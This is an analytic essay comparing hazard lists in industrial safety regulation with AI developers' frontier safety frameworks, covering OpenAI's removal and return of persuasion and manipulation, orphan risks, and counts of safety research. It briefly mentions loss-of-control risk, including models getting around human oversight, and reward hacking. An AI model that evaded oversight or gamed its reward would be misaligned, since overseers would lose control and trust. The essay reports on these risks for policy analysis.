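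Inquiries have a built-in bias towards finding neglect, because a hazard that a company controls well rarely produces a disaster to investigate.

Suppose an industry has ten equally dangerous hazards, each of which would cause one disaster a century if nobody worked on it. A regulator names eight of them, and companies reduce the risk from each of those by 90% but ignore the other two. The ignored hazards now cause two disasters a century and the named ones 0.8, so about seven in ten inquiries will find that companies overlooked an unnamed hazard. Those findings could all be accurate even though the list has cut disasters from ten a century to 2.8. If the companies had no resources to spare, the regulator made no mistake in leaving two hazards out.

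The Kemeny Commission investigated one accident, at Three Mile Island, when the United States had 72 operating reactors. None of them had ever had a large pipe break. The investigation could not show whether the work on large breaks had prevented one or whether they were so rare that none would have happened anyway.

Hindsight also makes warnings hard to judge. The Babcock & Wilcox memo looks decisive because the accident it predicted happened. To judge whether the company was unreasonable to leave it unresolved, we would need to know how many equally urgent memos its engineers wrote about accidents that never happened. The commission found other warnings about small leaks that nobody had followed up, so bad luck is a less likely explanation. Even so, inquiries provide much better evidence of how neglect happens than of how often it happens.

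### The argument against longer lists

In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, argued that adding each overlooked hazard to a list of regulated ones was no longer an effective approach. People still use the committee's report to argue about regulation in general. For example, Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, attached a copy to a submission on unpaid wages in Australia.

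The Robens committee counted nine groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them. Lawmakers had usually added a rule after a disaster, so the law covered old accidents better than new ones. Britain still had regulations on cutting files by hand, while about five million people worked in places that no workplace safety law covered, including schools, hospitals and airports. The committee thought so much detail also led people to regard safety as something inspectors imposed from outside, and made employers and workers apathetic about hazards they were best placed to notice.

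One of the committee's examples shows how it can be unclear which regulations cover a hazard. The fire brigade was asked for advice about demolishing tanks at Dudgeon's Wharf in London that had held myrcene oil. A factory inspector visited but was unsure which regulations applied, and referred the question to his superior. The petroleum licensing rules did not cover myrcene oil, so the government's explosives inspectors were not involved. Two weeks later, with the legal question still open, there was an explosion. The committee criticised the need for officials to work out whose rules applied before they could ask who knew most about the danger, but it did not claim that the legal confusion had caused the explosion.

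The committee's main statistical evidence gives weak support to its conclusion that much of the law missed the real problems. It had heard that only about one in six common accidents, such as falls and injuries from handling materials, involved a breach of a specific regulation. Effective rules could produce the same figure by preventing most of the accidents they cover. Without the rules, for example, there might be 100 accidents, 50 of which involve something the rules forbid. If the rules prevent 40 of those 50, then 60 accidents remain and ten of them, or one in six, involve a breach. The committee itself quoted the Chief Inspector of Factories as saying that physical safeguards now prevented a very large number of accidents.

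A survey of 140 construction sites is stronger evidence for the committee's view. Only 50 of the 270 accidents there clearly involved a breach of regulations. The survey concluded that extra regulations would not have prevented the others, because most came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

The committee therefore wanted fewer detailed rules and more responsibility for the companies that create the risks. It wanted to reserve prosecution for "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then gave employers a general duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a specific rule mentions the danger.

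Critics thought this let employers off lightly. Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022) cites the historian Chris Sirrs, who found that the committee quickly dismissed the trade unions' call for more inspectors and larger fines. Other critics, quoted in Health & Safety Matters' *Lesson in safety* (2022), called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together. A speaker on the other side, recorded in the House of Lords in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, pointed out that 638 inspectors were responsible for 198,000 factories. With about 310 factories per inspector, the chance of getting caught could not be an employer's only reason to take care. The unions could have used the same figures to argue that Britain needed more inspectors.

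Deaths at work in Britain have since fallen to about a tenth of what they were in the early 1970s, and Health & Safety Matters gives the Robens report much of the credit. But the death rate in factories had already dropped from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the laws that Robens criticised. Many of the most dangerous industries have also shrunk. The new approach may have helped, but the fall in deaths doesn't show how much.

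### How an offshore safety case works

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the first explosion to a pump that the night shift started without knowing its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. A list of approved equipment would not have prevented this. Cullen also worried that rules prescribing detailed solutions lead companies to put compliance ahead of broader safety.

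His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, as Barrell (1992) recounts, and the government promised regulations requiring every operator to prepare a safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe. In outline, the operator has to

1. describe the platform, its equipment and the work that people do on it;
2. identify everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a blowout, a ship collision or a helicopter crash;
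3. estimate how likely each accident is and how it would develop, including whether it would disable the defences against it;
4. show that it has reduced the risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth;
5. show that its management system will keep those controls working, and that people could shelter and escape if they failed;
6. submit the case to the regulator, and revise it when the platform or the understanding of its risks changes.

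A conventional rule might require a fire pump of a certain size. Under a safety case, the operator must show that the pump would still work after the explosion that started the fire. The regulator can reject the case, and the operator may not run the platform without an accepted one, which makes a safety case stricter than self-regulation. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993), the big oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms" before Piper Alpha.

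The European code borrows much of this, but a signatory sends its report to the AI Office without having to wait for approval. AI developers also have much less evidence to use at the third step. Offshore engineers can estimate how often a pipe will leak from years of records of leaks and equipment failures, but nobody has comparable records of models escaping control.

### Evidence on duties to plan

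Safety cases are hard to evaluate. The British regulations requiring them came into force in May 1993 and, after a transition, covered all of the country's offshore installations, so researchers had no similar British installations without safety cases for comparison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) evaluated the regulations, but it also enforced them.

American states offer a better test, because only some of them passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studies these laws as examples of management-based regulation. Each plant reviews its own processes and chooses its own goals and procedures, and the law sets no pollution limit or method of reduction. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a voluntary scheme that works in the same way, the chemical industry's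 Responsible Care programme. Managers must assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but need not reach any particular level of safety.

Bennear found that plants subject to the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than plants in other states. This is encouraging, since a manager could have satisfied the law by writing a plan and ignoring it. Some plants presumably found that they were wasting expensive chemicals, which gave them a financial reason to use less. An AI developer that looks for harm to its users' mental health may find that the remedy makes its product less engaging, so it can't count on a similar benefit from fixing the problem.

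There are two further reasons for caution about this result. The plants reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. More importantly, these chemicals were already on a government list, and plants had to measure them. Bennear's study therefore shows that companies can find their own ways to reduce a known hazard, but it does not test whether a duty to search leads them to hazards that nobody has listed, which is the main purpose of the European residual duty.

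### When the search becomes paperwork

Texas City is a warning because OSHA's process safety standard already required companies to find and control their own hazards. BP met many of its formal requirements. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that all five refineries had active programmes for analysing hazards, but that the system as a whole did not ensure that they identified hazards adequately or analysed them rigorously. Internal auditors concentrated on whether the management systems required by law existed, and apparently did not check whether those systems made the refineries safer. Auditors repeatedly found some of the same faults, and equipment inspections ran late.

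A duty to search for hazards can turn into the same box-ticking that Kemeny and Robens blamed on detailed rules. It is also harder to enforce than a required test, because the inspector must argue that a competent company would have found the unlisted hazard, usually against engineers who know the plant far better. This is easier to argue after an accident, which may already have killed people.

Better enforcement takes inspectors who could do the analysis themselves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigator said that OSHA had too few people qualified to enforce its process safety standard, and the board recommended more inspections and more inspectors. Keeping the standard current has proved harder. Two decades after the explosion, the board had closed all but one of the 26 recommendations from its investigation, and the one still open was for OSHA to revise the standard.

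## AI developers' risk lists before and after regulation

Some of the largest AI developers now publish two lists of severe hazards, one in a voluntary safety framework and one in a compliance framework meant to satisfy SB 53, the European code or both. If a hazard is only in the compliance framework, the company may well have listed it because of the rule.

These documents are weak evidence of safety effort, but their dates can be used to check whether a company or a regulator chose a hazard first.

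### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion, meaning the use of models to convince people to change their beliefs. Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations deal with risk, traces the framework's history in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). At first OpenAI treated persuasion as seriously as the other three risks, with a scale from low to critical and its own evaluations and thresholds.

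No law required AI developers to include persuasion in their risk lists, but it was a fairly standard choice. The Carnegie Endowment (December 2024) published possible "tripwires", or capabilities that would signal serious danger, in four domains that covered nearly all earlier proposals. One was the ability to make professional persuasion much more cost-effective.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. The second version of its safety framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company would stop testing models for persuasion before release. It would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service, and monitor released models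 for violations.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception as models became more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, warned that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. But an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly bad than help with a chemical weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found that chatbots can also talk people out of conspiracy theories.

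Maynard objects to the loss of accountability. After OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk list, it had no published threshold for that risk, no commitment to respond in a particular way and no dated public record of how its policy changed. The company may have kept working on the problem, but outsiders had less basis for holding it accountable.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers "harmful manipulation". Maynard considers this largely the old persuasion category under a somewhat narrower name. OpenAI (2026) described the new document as a response to specific regulatory obligations and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

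OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its safety rules. In September, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, still counted only two labelled versions of the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion therefore appears to have returned only to the document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

### Three hazards with tiers and one without

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the legal texts. Its definition of loss of control combines the European and Californian wording and includes serious crimes by the model, which California lists separately. It also uses California's numerical threshold for deaths and damage. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document and helps decide which are needed.

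The four hazards get very different treatment:

| Hazard | Does OpenAI estimate its probability and severity? | Risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Three |
| CBRN | Yes | Three, mainly for biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet | None |

The tiers describe what a model can do. For cyber offence, a tier 1 model gives help roughly equivalent to public resources, or assists with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model lets a small organisation automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI runs evaluations before deployment to check whether a model may have reached a new tier, then considers other evidence, such as tests by human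 experts.

OpenAI provides a short paragraph on manipulation instead of tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is new as a systemic risk area. This is only partly convincing, since the company had already built a graded scale for persuasion in 2023. OpenAI also wrote tiers for loss of control even though most of them are exploratory, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why manipulation has none.

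OpenAI's other reason, which has some merit, is that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. An influence operation needs many accounts, a target audience and a way to spread its messages, and a test of how well the model argues in a single conversation won't reveal any of these. A company that monitors its service might notice 50 accounts requesting the same political message in different voices.

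But cyberattacks also depend on who carries them out and with what equipment, and OpenAI tests for those before release as well as monitoring afterwards. The usefulness of monitoring is a better reason to monitor than to skip testing, because the company could at least use a test to decide how closely to watch a new model. Monitoring also cannot cover conversations the company never sees, such as those with a copy of a model running on someone else's computer.

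The missing tiers may be a compliance problem, because the European code requires measurable tiers for all four of its specified risks. However, the Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the code. The full version could contain tiers for manipulation that only the AI Office can see.

It is unclear whether OpenAI now does more about manipulation. In April 2025 it described usage rules, monitoring and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 it again emphasised monitoring, and added that it was in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk. Developing it may involve new effort, but the May 2026 document gives no staff numbers or budget for it, and most of the protection the document describes could have existed a year earlier.

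SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI's paragraph on manipulation makes few specific promises that the company could break. A tier for manipulation with a required response would give regulators much more to enforce.

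### What other developers list

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' voluntary risk lists, and its companion *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives the dates of the versions. The table combines both sources with the companies' own later descriptions. Companies revise these documents often, so some 2025 versions may no longer be current.

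| Company | Document and date | Kind | Main hazards | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Voluntary | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Removed |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Compliance | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | Listed, without tiers |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3, May 2026 | Voluntary | Thresholds include chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research | No threshold mentioned in the version history |
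| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as announced in December 2025 | Compliance | Cyber, CBRN, sabotage, loss of control | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described by July 2026 | Compliance | The same, plus manipulation | Listed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, September 2025 | Voluntary | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Listed |
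| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, July 2025 | Voluntary | Cyber, chemical and biological | Not listed |

Anthropic's compliance framework has changed in much the same way as OpenAI's. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, its summary of the risks did not include manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page did. Unlike SB 53, the European code names manipulation, and the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties on 2 August.

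It is hard to tell when Anthropic added manipulation to its framework, or how much it promised. The framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it publishes them. A changelog remains, but readers can't check it against the earlier versions.

Anthropic was still refining the thresholds for its own priorities in 2026, according to the version history of its voluntary policy. It clarified the threshold for automated AI research in April and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The history includes no mention of an equivalent threshold for manipulation.

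Google DeepMind differs in that its voluntary framework lists manipulation alongside CBRN and cyber. The framework organises risks around capability thresholds, so Google considers it possible to define a level of manipulative ability that matters, which weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring. Version 3.0 of the framework came out about ten weeks after the Commission published the code. Google may have been responding to the code, or may have thought manipulation worth tracking anyway.

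Meta's version 1.1 is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the code and four days before Meta announced that it would not sign. If signing the code leads companies to list manipulation, Meta should be slower to add it than the signatories. This test is weak, because the Act itself could also lead Meta to add it.

Voluntary frameworks also cover some hazards that the laws do not name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track the risk of AI speeding up AI research, which neither the European code nor SB 53 lists as a separate hazard. OpenAI's compliance document mentions self-improvement under the category of loss of control.

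Compliance frameworks may also contain weaker commitments than voluntary ones on the hazards they cover. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who says the company's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and places no binding limits on internal use of models. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only in certain cases where a model might get around human oversight. Both companies say their voluntary frameworks remain in force. If either company later dropped its voluntary framework, commitments that the law never required could disappear, which would be a form of displacement.

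### Has the duty to search added any hazards?

OpenAI's public list has the same four hazards as the European code. Anthropic's list includes sabotage by AI systems separately, but this overlaps heavily with loss of control and was already part of the company's voluntary work. A developer that took seriously the European duty to look for hazards beyond those four might have added, for instance, harm to users' mental health.

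OpenAI describes its search for risks as a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry groups, governments and legal requirements. The company may have considered mental health, discrimination and the other examples in the code and concluded for good reasons that none qualified, or it may have started from the four legal categories and gone no further. Both would produce the same published list, so a reader could tell which happened only by seeing which hazards OpenAI rejected and why.

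A company could also have added a hazard for a particular model without changing its general framework, which would be less visible, because developers select risks separately for each model under the code and report on them to the AI Office. Still, neither company's public list shows a new hazard resulting from the search.

Developers' commitments to this kind of search were weak before European enforcement began. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoted the relevant text and suggested an improvement.

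Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm without a fixed list of harms. The frameworks were mostly limited to predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyberattacks.

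A company that copied the best practice found at any competitor for each criterion would score only 47% on identifying risks. It would score 75% on governance, which includes internal audits and who makes decisions. Companies may do better on governance because they can borrow much of it from older industries.

The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure written commitments, so a company that searches well for new hazards but doesn't promise to do so would score badly. They also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of the same researchers, Siméon Campos, and people who disagree with it would score companies differently. But the main finding about unknown risks is clear-cut. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes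 that existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk, and that their effectiveness is uncertain.

The low scores on unknown risks show that companies' written frameworks concentrate on known risks, but they are weak evidence that the laws caused this, because the frameworks were voluntary and European enforcement was still months away. A later assessment could test whether the European duty helps by checking whether companies that signed the code improved more on these criteria than companies that didn't.

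The EU went further in naming hazards when it regulated social media. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from illegal content, as well as risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A very large social network must therefore always assess serious harm to its users' mental health, while the developer of a general-purpose model may consider this harm and discard it. Platforms' risk reports are a limited guide to how AI developers will use their residual duty, because the platforms' list leaves few serious hazards unnamed.

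### Maynard's explanation of "orphan risks"

Maynard offers a more general account of why some hazards disappear from company lists. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four "filters" that affect which risks tend to survive in a framework that a company writes for itself:

- measurability, or how well anyone can measure the risk;
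- severity, or whether the harm would be bad enough;
- auditability, or whether someone can check how the company deals with it;
- competitive cost, or what the company would lose to rivals by acting on it.

A risk that a company doesn't select for itself may become an "orphan risk", which no one in the company's main safety process looks after. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. His main example is harmful manipulation. He finds that companies discuss it fluently where the law compels them to, but most leave it out of their own frameworks.

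The filters are plausible, but persuasion is a poor case for telling which of them matters because several could apply to it. It is hard to measure and audit, it rarely kills anyone directly, and restricting it could make a product less attractive. OpenAI cited severity when it dropped the category in 2025 and, in 2026, cited the difficulty of useful testing, though either reason could have been enough.

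Loss of control is hard to measure, and OpenAI says that most of its tiers for it are exploratory, but the company tracks it anyway. This suggests that a potentially catastrophic risk can stay on the list even if nobody knows how to measure it well. By contrast, researchers can study harm to mental health in large numbers of users, but the deaths and injuries occur one at a time. If severity matters most, better measurement will not be enough to get mental health into these frameworks.

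The safety differential also depends on which regulator's list is used for comparison. OpenAI's voluntary framework omits manipulation, which is a gap when measured against the European code but not against California's SB 53, which doesn't name manipulation either. The differential can also run the other way, since companies track automated AI research, which has no separate legal category. Because the differential compares lists, a large gap does not necessarily mean that a company neglects the missing hazards.

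Maynard's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?* describes how the AI model Claude Fable 5 researched and drafted the paper under his direction on 2 and 3 July 2026. The model read company frameworks, laws and securities filings, devised four possible papers and had three simulated referees score them. Maynard found the draft tiring to read, so the model rebuilt it around the story of persuasion.

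Maynard then spent another three days rewriting the paper himself. In *Publish or Perish*, he says he changed relatively little of the substance, leaving the model's ideas and analysis intact overall. He also says he read and edited each draft closely and checked its claims and citations.

This matters most for the four filters, which are an interpretation that a model made by one of the four companies helped to produce. The dates and contents of OpenAI's documents are easy to check, and press reports and OpenAI's own text confirm the main events. Simulated referees are a poor substitute for independent ones because they may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the draft. The paper is also a preprint. It uses persuasion as its central case partly because this made the paper easier to read, so the case should not be taken as typical of all the hazards that companies leave out.

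### Are voluntary commitments getting weaker?

Developers might weaken their voluntary frameworks if they start to treat the legal minimum as sufficient. Zhu's study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared the changes with any explanation the company had published. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Companies often did not tell readers about these changes. Zhu counts a change as "material" if it alters, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or what the company must do. Under the stricter of two measures, a change is "silent" if the company's account does not say that this particular commitment changed in this direction, and 64% of material changes were silent. Under the looser measure, a change is silent only if the account does not even mention the general type of commitment, and 30% were silent. On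 the strict measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one.

The figure of three-quarters may be somewhat too high. When a revision made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu's rules required counting it as weaker. An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding, and models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 codings individually, but no other person coded the documents independently.

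The study also does not show that regulation caused the weakening. Its overall figures combine revisions made before and after the rules, and commitments on named and unnamed hazards. Some well-known cutbacks came early, including OpenAI's removal of persuasion. A researcher could use the same documents to test for displacement by checking whether commitments on unnamed hazards began to weaken faster than those on named hazards after July 2025.

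When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the developer can justify the revision in general terms without identifying every commitment it changed. Zhu therefore recommends that laws also require a list of the changes.

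### Did the laws follow the companies?

Companies listed most of these hazards before regulators named them, and California's lawmakers knew this. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces a finding in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily established safety frameworks. The legislature objected that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. For these hazards, a match between companies' lists and the law is therefore poor evidence that the law changed companies' priorities.

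Companies also propose which hazards future laws should cover. In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) recommended requiring developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The list does not include manipulation. Developers would also have to publish the test results, report on their overall risks every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

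Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a federal law follows the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. Company practice can therefore influence state law, which can then influence a company's proposal for federal law. In 2025 Anthropic asked for a federal law on CBRN harms and on harms from models acting autonomously against people's intentions. By 2026 it had added cyber operations and automated research, and narrowed CBRN to biological weapons.

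Anthropic's voluntary policy has covered automated research for some time. If Congress adopted the proposal, Anthropic's work on that risk would fully match the law from the first day, but the law would not have caused the match.

Anthropic says it chose the four risks because they could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects that the list may need to change. Developers know a lot about what their models can do, so lawmakers have good reason to listen to them. But a company also benefits from a law that requires what it already does, especially if its rivals do less. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that already exist, such as military uses of AI. A list in a law is not an independent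 standard for judging the companies that helped to shape it, though none of this proves that Anthropic's proposals have determined what any law names.

Manipulation is more informative because OpenAI and European regulators reached opposite conclusions about it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk list in April 2025, the draft European code was also becoming more lenient. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, nevertheless made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks, so the Commission did not copy OpenAI's current list on this hazard.

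OpenAI then included manipulation in its compliance framework, and Anthropic added it to a compliance framework whose original summary had not mentioned it. California's SB 53 does not require companies to list manipulation. This is fairly good evidence that the European code led the two companies to list a hazard they would otherwise have left out of their frameworks.

The companies might instead have become more worried about manipulation as models improved. If so, OpenAI would probably have restored persuasion to its Preparedness Framework too, but it had not published a new version by September 2026. Maynard also sees little evidence that the risk suddenly grew in the year before OpenAI listed it again. Google's voluntary listing suggests that a company can have its own reasons for naming a risk, though Google had also signed the code.

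The same history is much weaker evidence of displacement. OpenAI dropped persuasion before the European code was final and before California passed SB 53, and it explained the decision by the scale of harm its framework was meant to prevent. That severity threshold is enough to explain the decision. OpenAI may also have expected the rules to focus on other hazards, and the more lenient European draft may have made persuasion easier to drop, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests this.

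## Research papers, evaluations, staff and money

Counts of a company's papers, tests and staff are better evidence of what its people work on than its list of risks, which shows what it has promised to watch. Several research groups have counted papers and tests and found very little published work on whether people become dependent on chatbots or lose skills by relying on them.

Most of the data predate the European code and SB 53, and most of the counts do not compare named hazards with unnamed ones. In the count that comes closest, researchers publish more about discrimination, which is on neither short list, than about weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse material combined, so unnamed hazards are not all neglected.

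### Papers from the companies

In September 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an early count of safety papers, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified each paper by the technique that best fitted its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. The largest group, 31 papers, was about training models with human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), ten about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine about safety evaluations.

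Delaney and colleagues counted only research relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents, which excluded most work on stereotypes or privacy. They also sorted papers by technique, which obscures the hazards each paper addresses. For example, a method that makes a model refuse requests more reliably could help block requests for both nerve agents and suicide instructions, but it counts once, under robustness.

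Delaney and colleagues considered companies' incentives by asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its product more useful. Human feedback, the most popular subject, began partly as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. They expected regulation to encourage work on evaluations, because governments were starting to require them, but warned that companies might design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

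*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much larger count that does include everyday harms. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then a check with an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

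The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and testing. A separate keyword search covered medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other subjects where a deployed model could do damage. After the adjustment for authorship, the search found 67 company papers, or 4% of the total, compared with 6% for the universities. Only six of the company papers were about behavioural matters such as persuasion and flattery, and no paper from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

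The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety research. Only about one in six of all those papers concerned safety or reliability. The 4% also includes papers that were not about safety. Only 18% of the papers that mentioned finance were about safety, as were 26% of those that mentioned medicine. A paper on using a language model to predict share prices could count towards the 4% because its abstract contains the word "financial".

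There was also no matching search for biological weapons or cyberattacks. If such a search had found 30 company papers, those hazards would have made up 2% of the total, and everyday harms would have looked well covered by comparison. Some of the supposedly neglected subjects are also close to named hazards. Persuasion overlaps with harmful manipulation in the European code, and the "behavioural" keywords include reward hacking, a standard concern in loss-of-control research, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

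One detail does fit the theory that developers work on the faults their customers notice. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, but only slightly more on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors (28 to 24). On misinformation, which rarely bothers paying customers, the universities published 53 papers and the companies published eight.

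Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial pressure and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Their data can't separate these causes from changes in what companies choose to publish. The companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back from competitors. The count also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. System cards are an obvious place to look for work on dangerous capabilities, so the count may especially understate work on named hazards.

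### Documents and conference papers searched by topic

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched system cards, technical reports and blog posts from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on 14 topics. The documents covered seven model families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek. They then read the matching passages to check that the keywords had the intended meaning. A topic counted if developers discussed it, tested for it or said they intended to reduce it.

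Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start of the period. Cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats gained attention in its last two years. Addiction and deskilling (losing skills through lack of practice) hardly appeared. Any relevant mention counted, however brief.

The second half of the study covers papers presented at leading AI conferences by universities as well as companies. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with cognitive or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling in the four years they studied.

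Their published keywords include "addiction", "dependence" and "emotional", but not "suicide", "self-harm" or "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to agree with users. They also couldn't check every match by hand, as they had with the companies' documents. The true number of papers on mental and cognitive health is therefore probably higher than ten, but even ten times as many would be about 5% of the safety papers.

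False information and discrimination were the two most common subjects. Substantially fewer papers covered malicious uses, which included weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse material. Researchers therefore study much besides the hazards in the new laws. The ranking leaves out loss of control, however, and including it could change the result considerably, because alignment was a large part of the companies' own research in the earlier counts.

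A company's safety framework may reveal little about its research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only a minority of developers' safety frameworks address unlawful discrimination at scale. Yet discrimination has been one of the main subjects of safety research for years.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern:

- companies have to comply with regulations;
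- they want products that customers trust and enjoy using;
- some harms are easier to identify than others;
- researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress;
- the AI industry has a strong influence on what academics study.

They say the list relies heavily on their own perception. They use "regulation" to mean laws on matters such as discrimination, hate speech and illegal content, so they are not claiming that the lists in SB 53 or the European code drew effort away from mental health.

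If they are right about regulation, discrimination is a poor example of a hazard that laws ignore, because older laws have covered it for decades even though it is missing from the short lists. Dependence and deskilling are better examples, and the count for them is close to zero. One would expect that if naming a hazard matters, but also if ease of measurement matters. A researcher can check a single answer for a racial slur in seconds, while finding out whether someone has become worse at writing takes months and a comparison group.

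Comparing Chinese and American developers may help separate the two explanations. China's recent rules on humanlike AI services, as Chalkidis and Søgaard describe them, include assessments of mental health risk, limits on usage time and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. User dependence is no easier to measure in China than in the United States, so if Alibaba and DeepSeek start to report on it well before their American rivals do, the rules are a likely reason.

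### What developers report about social harms

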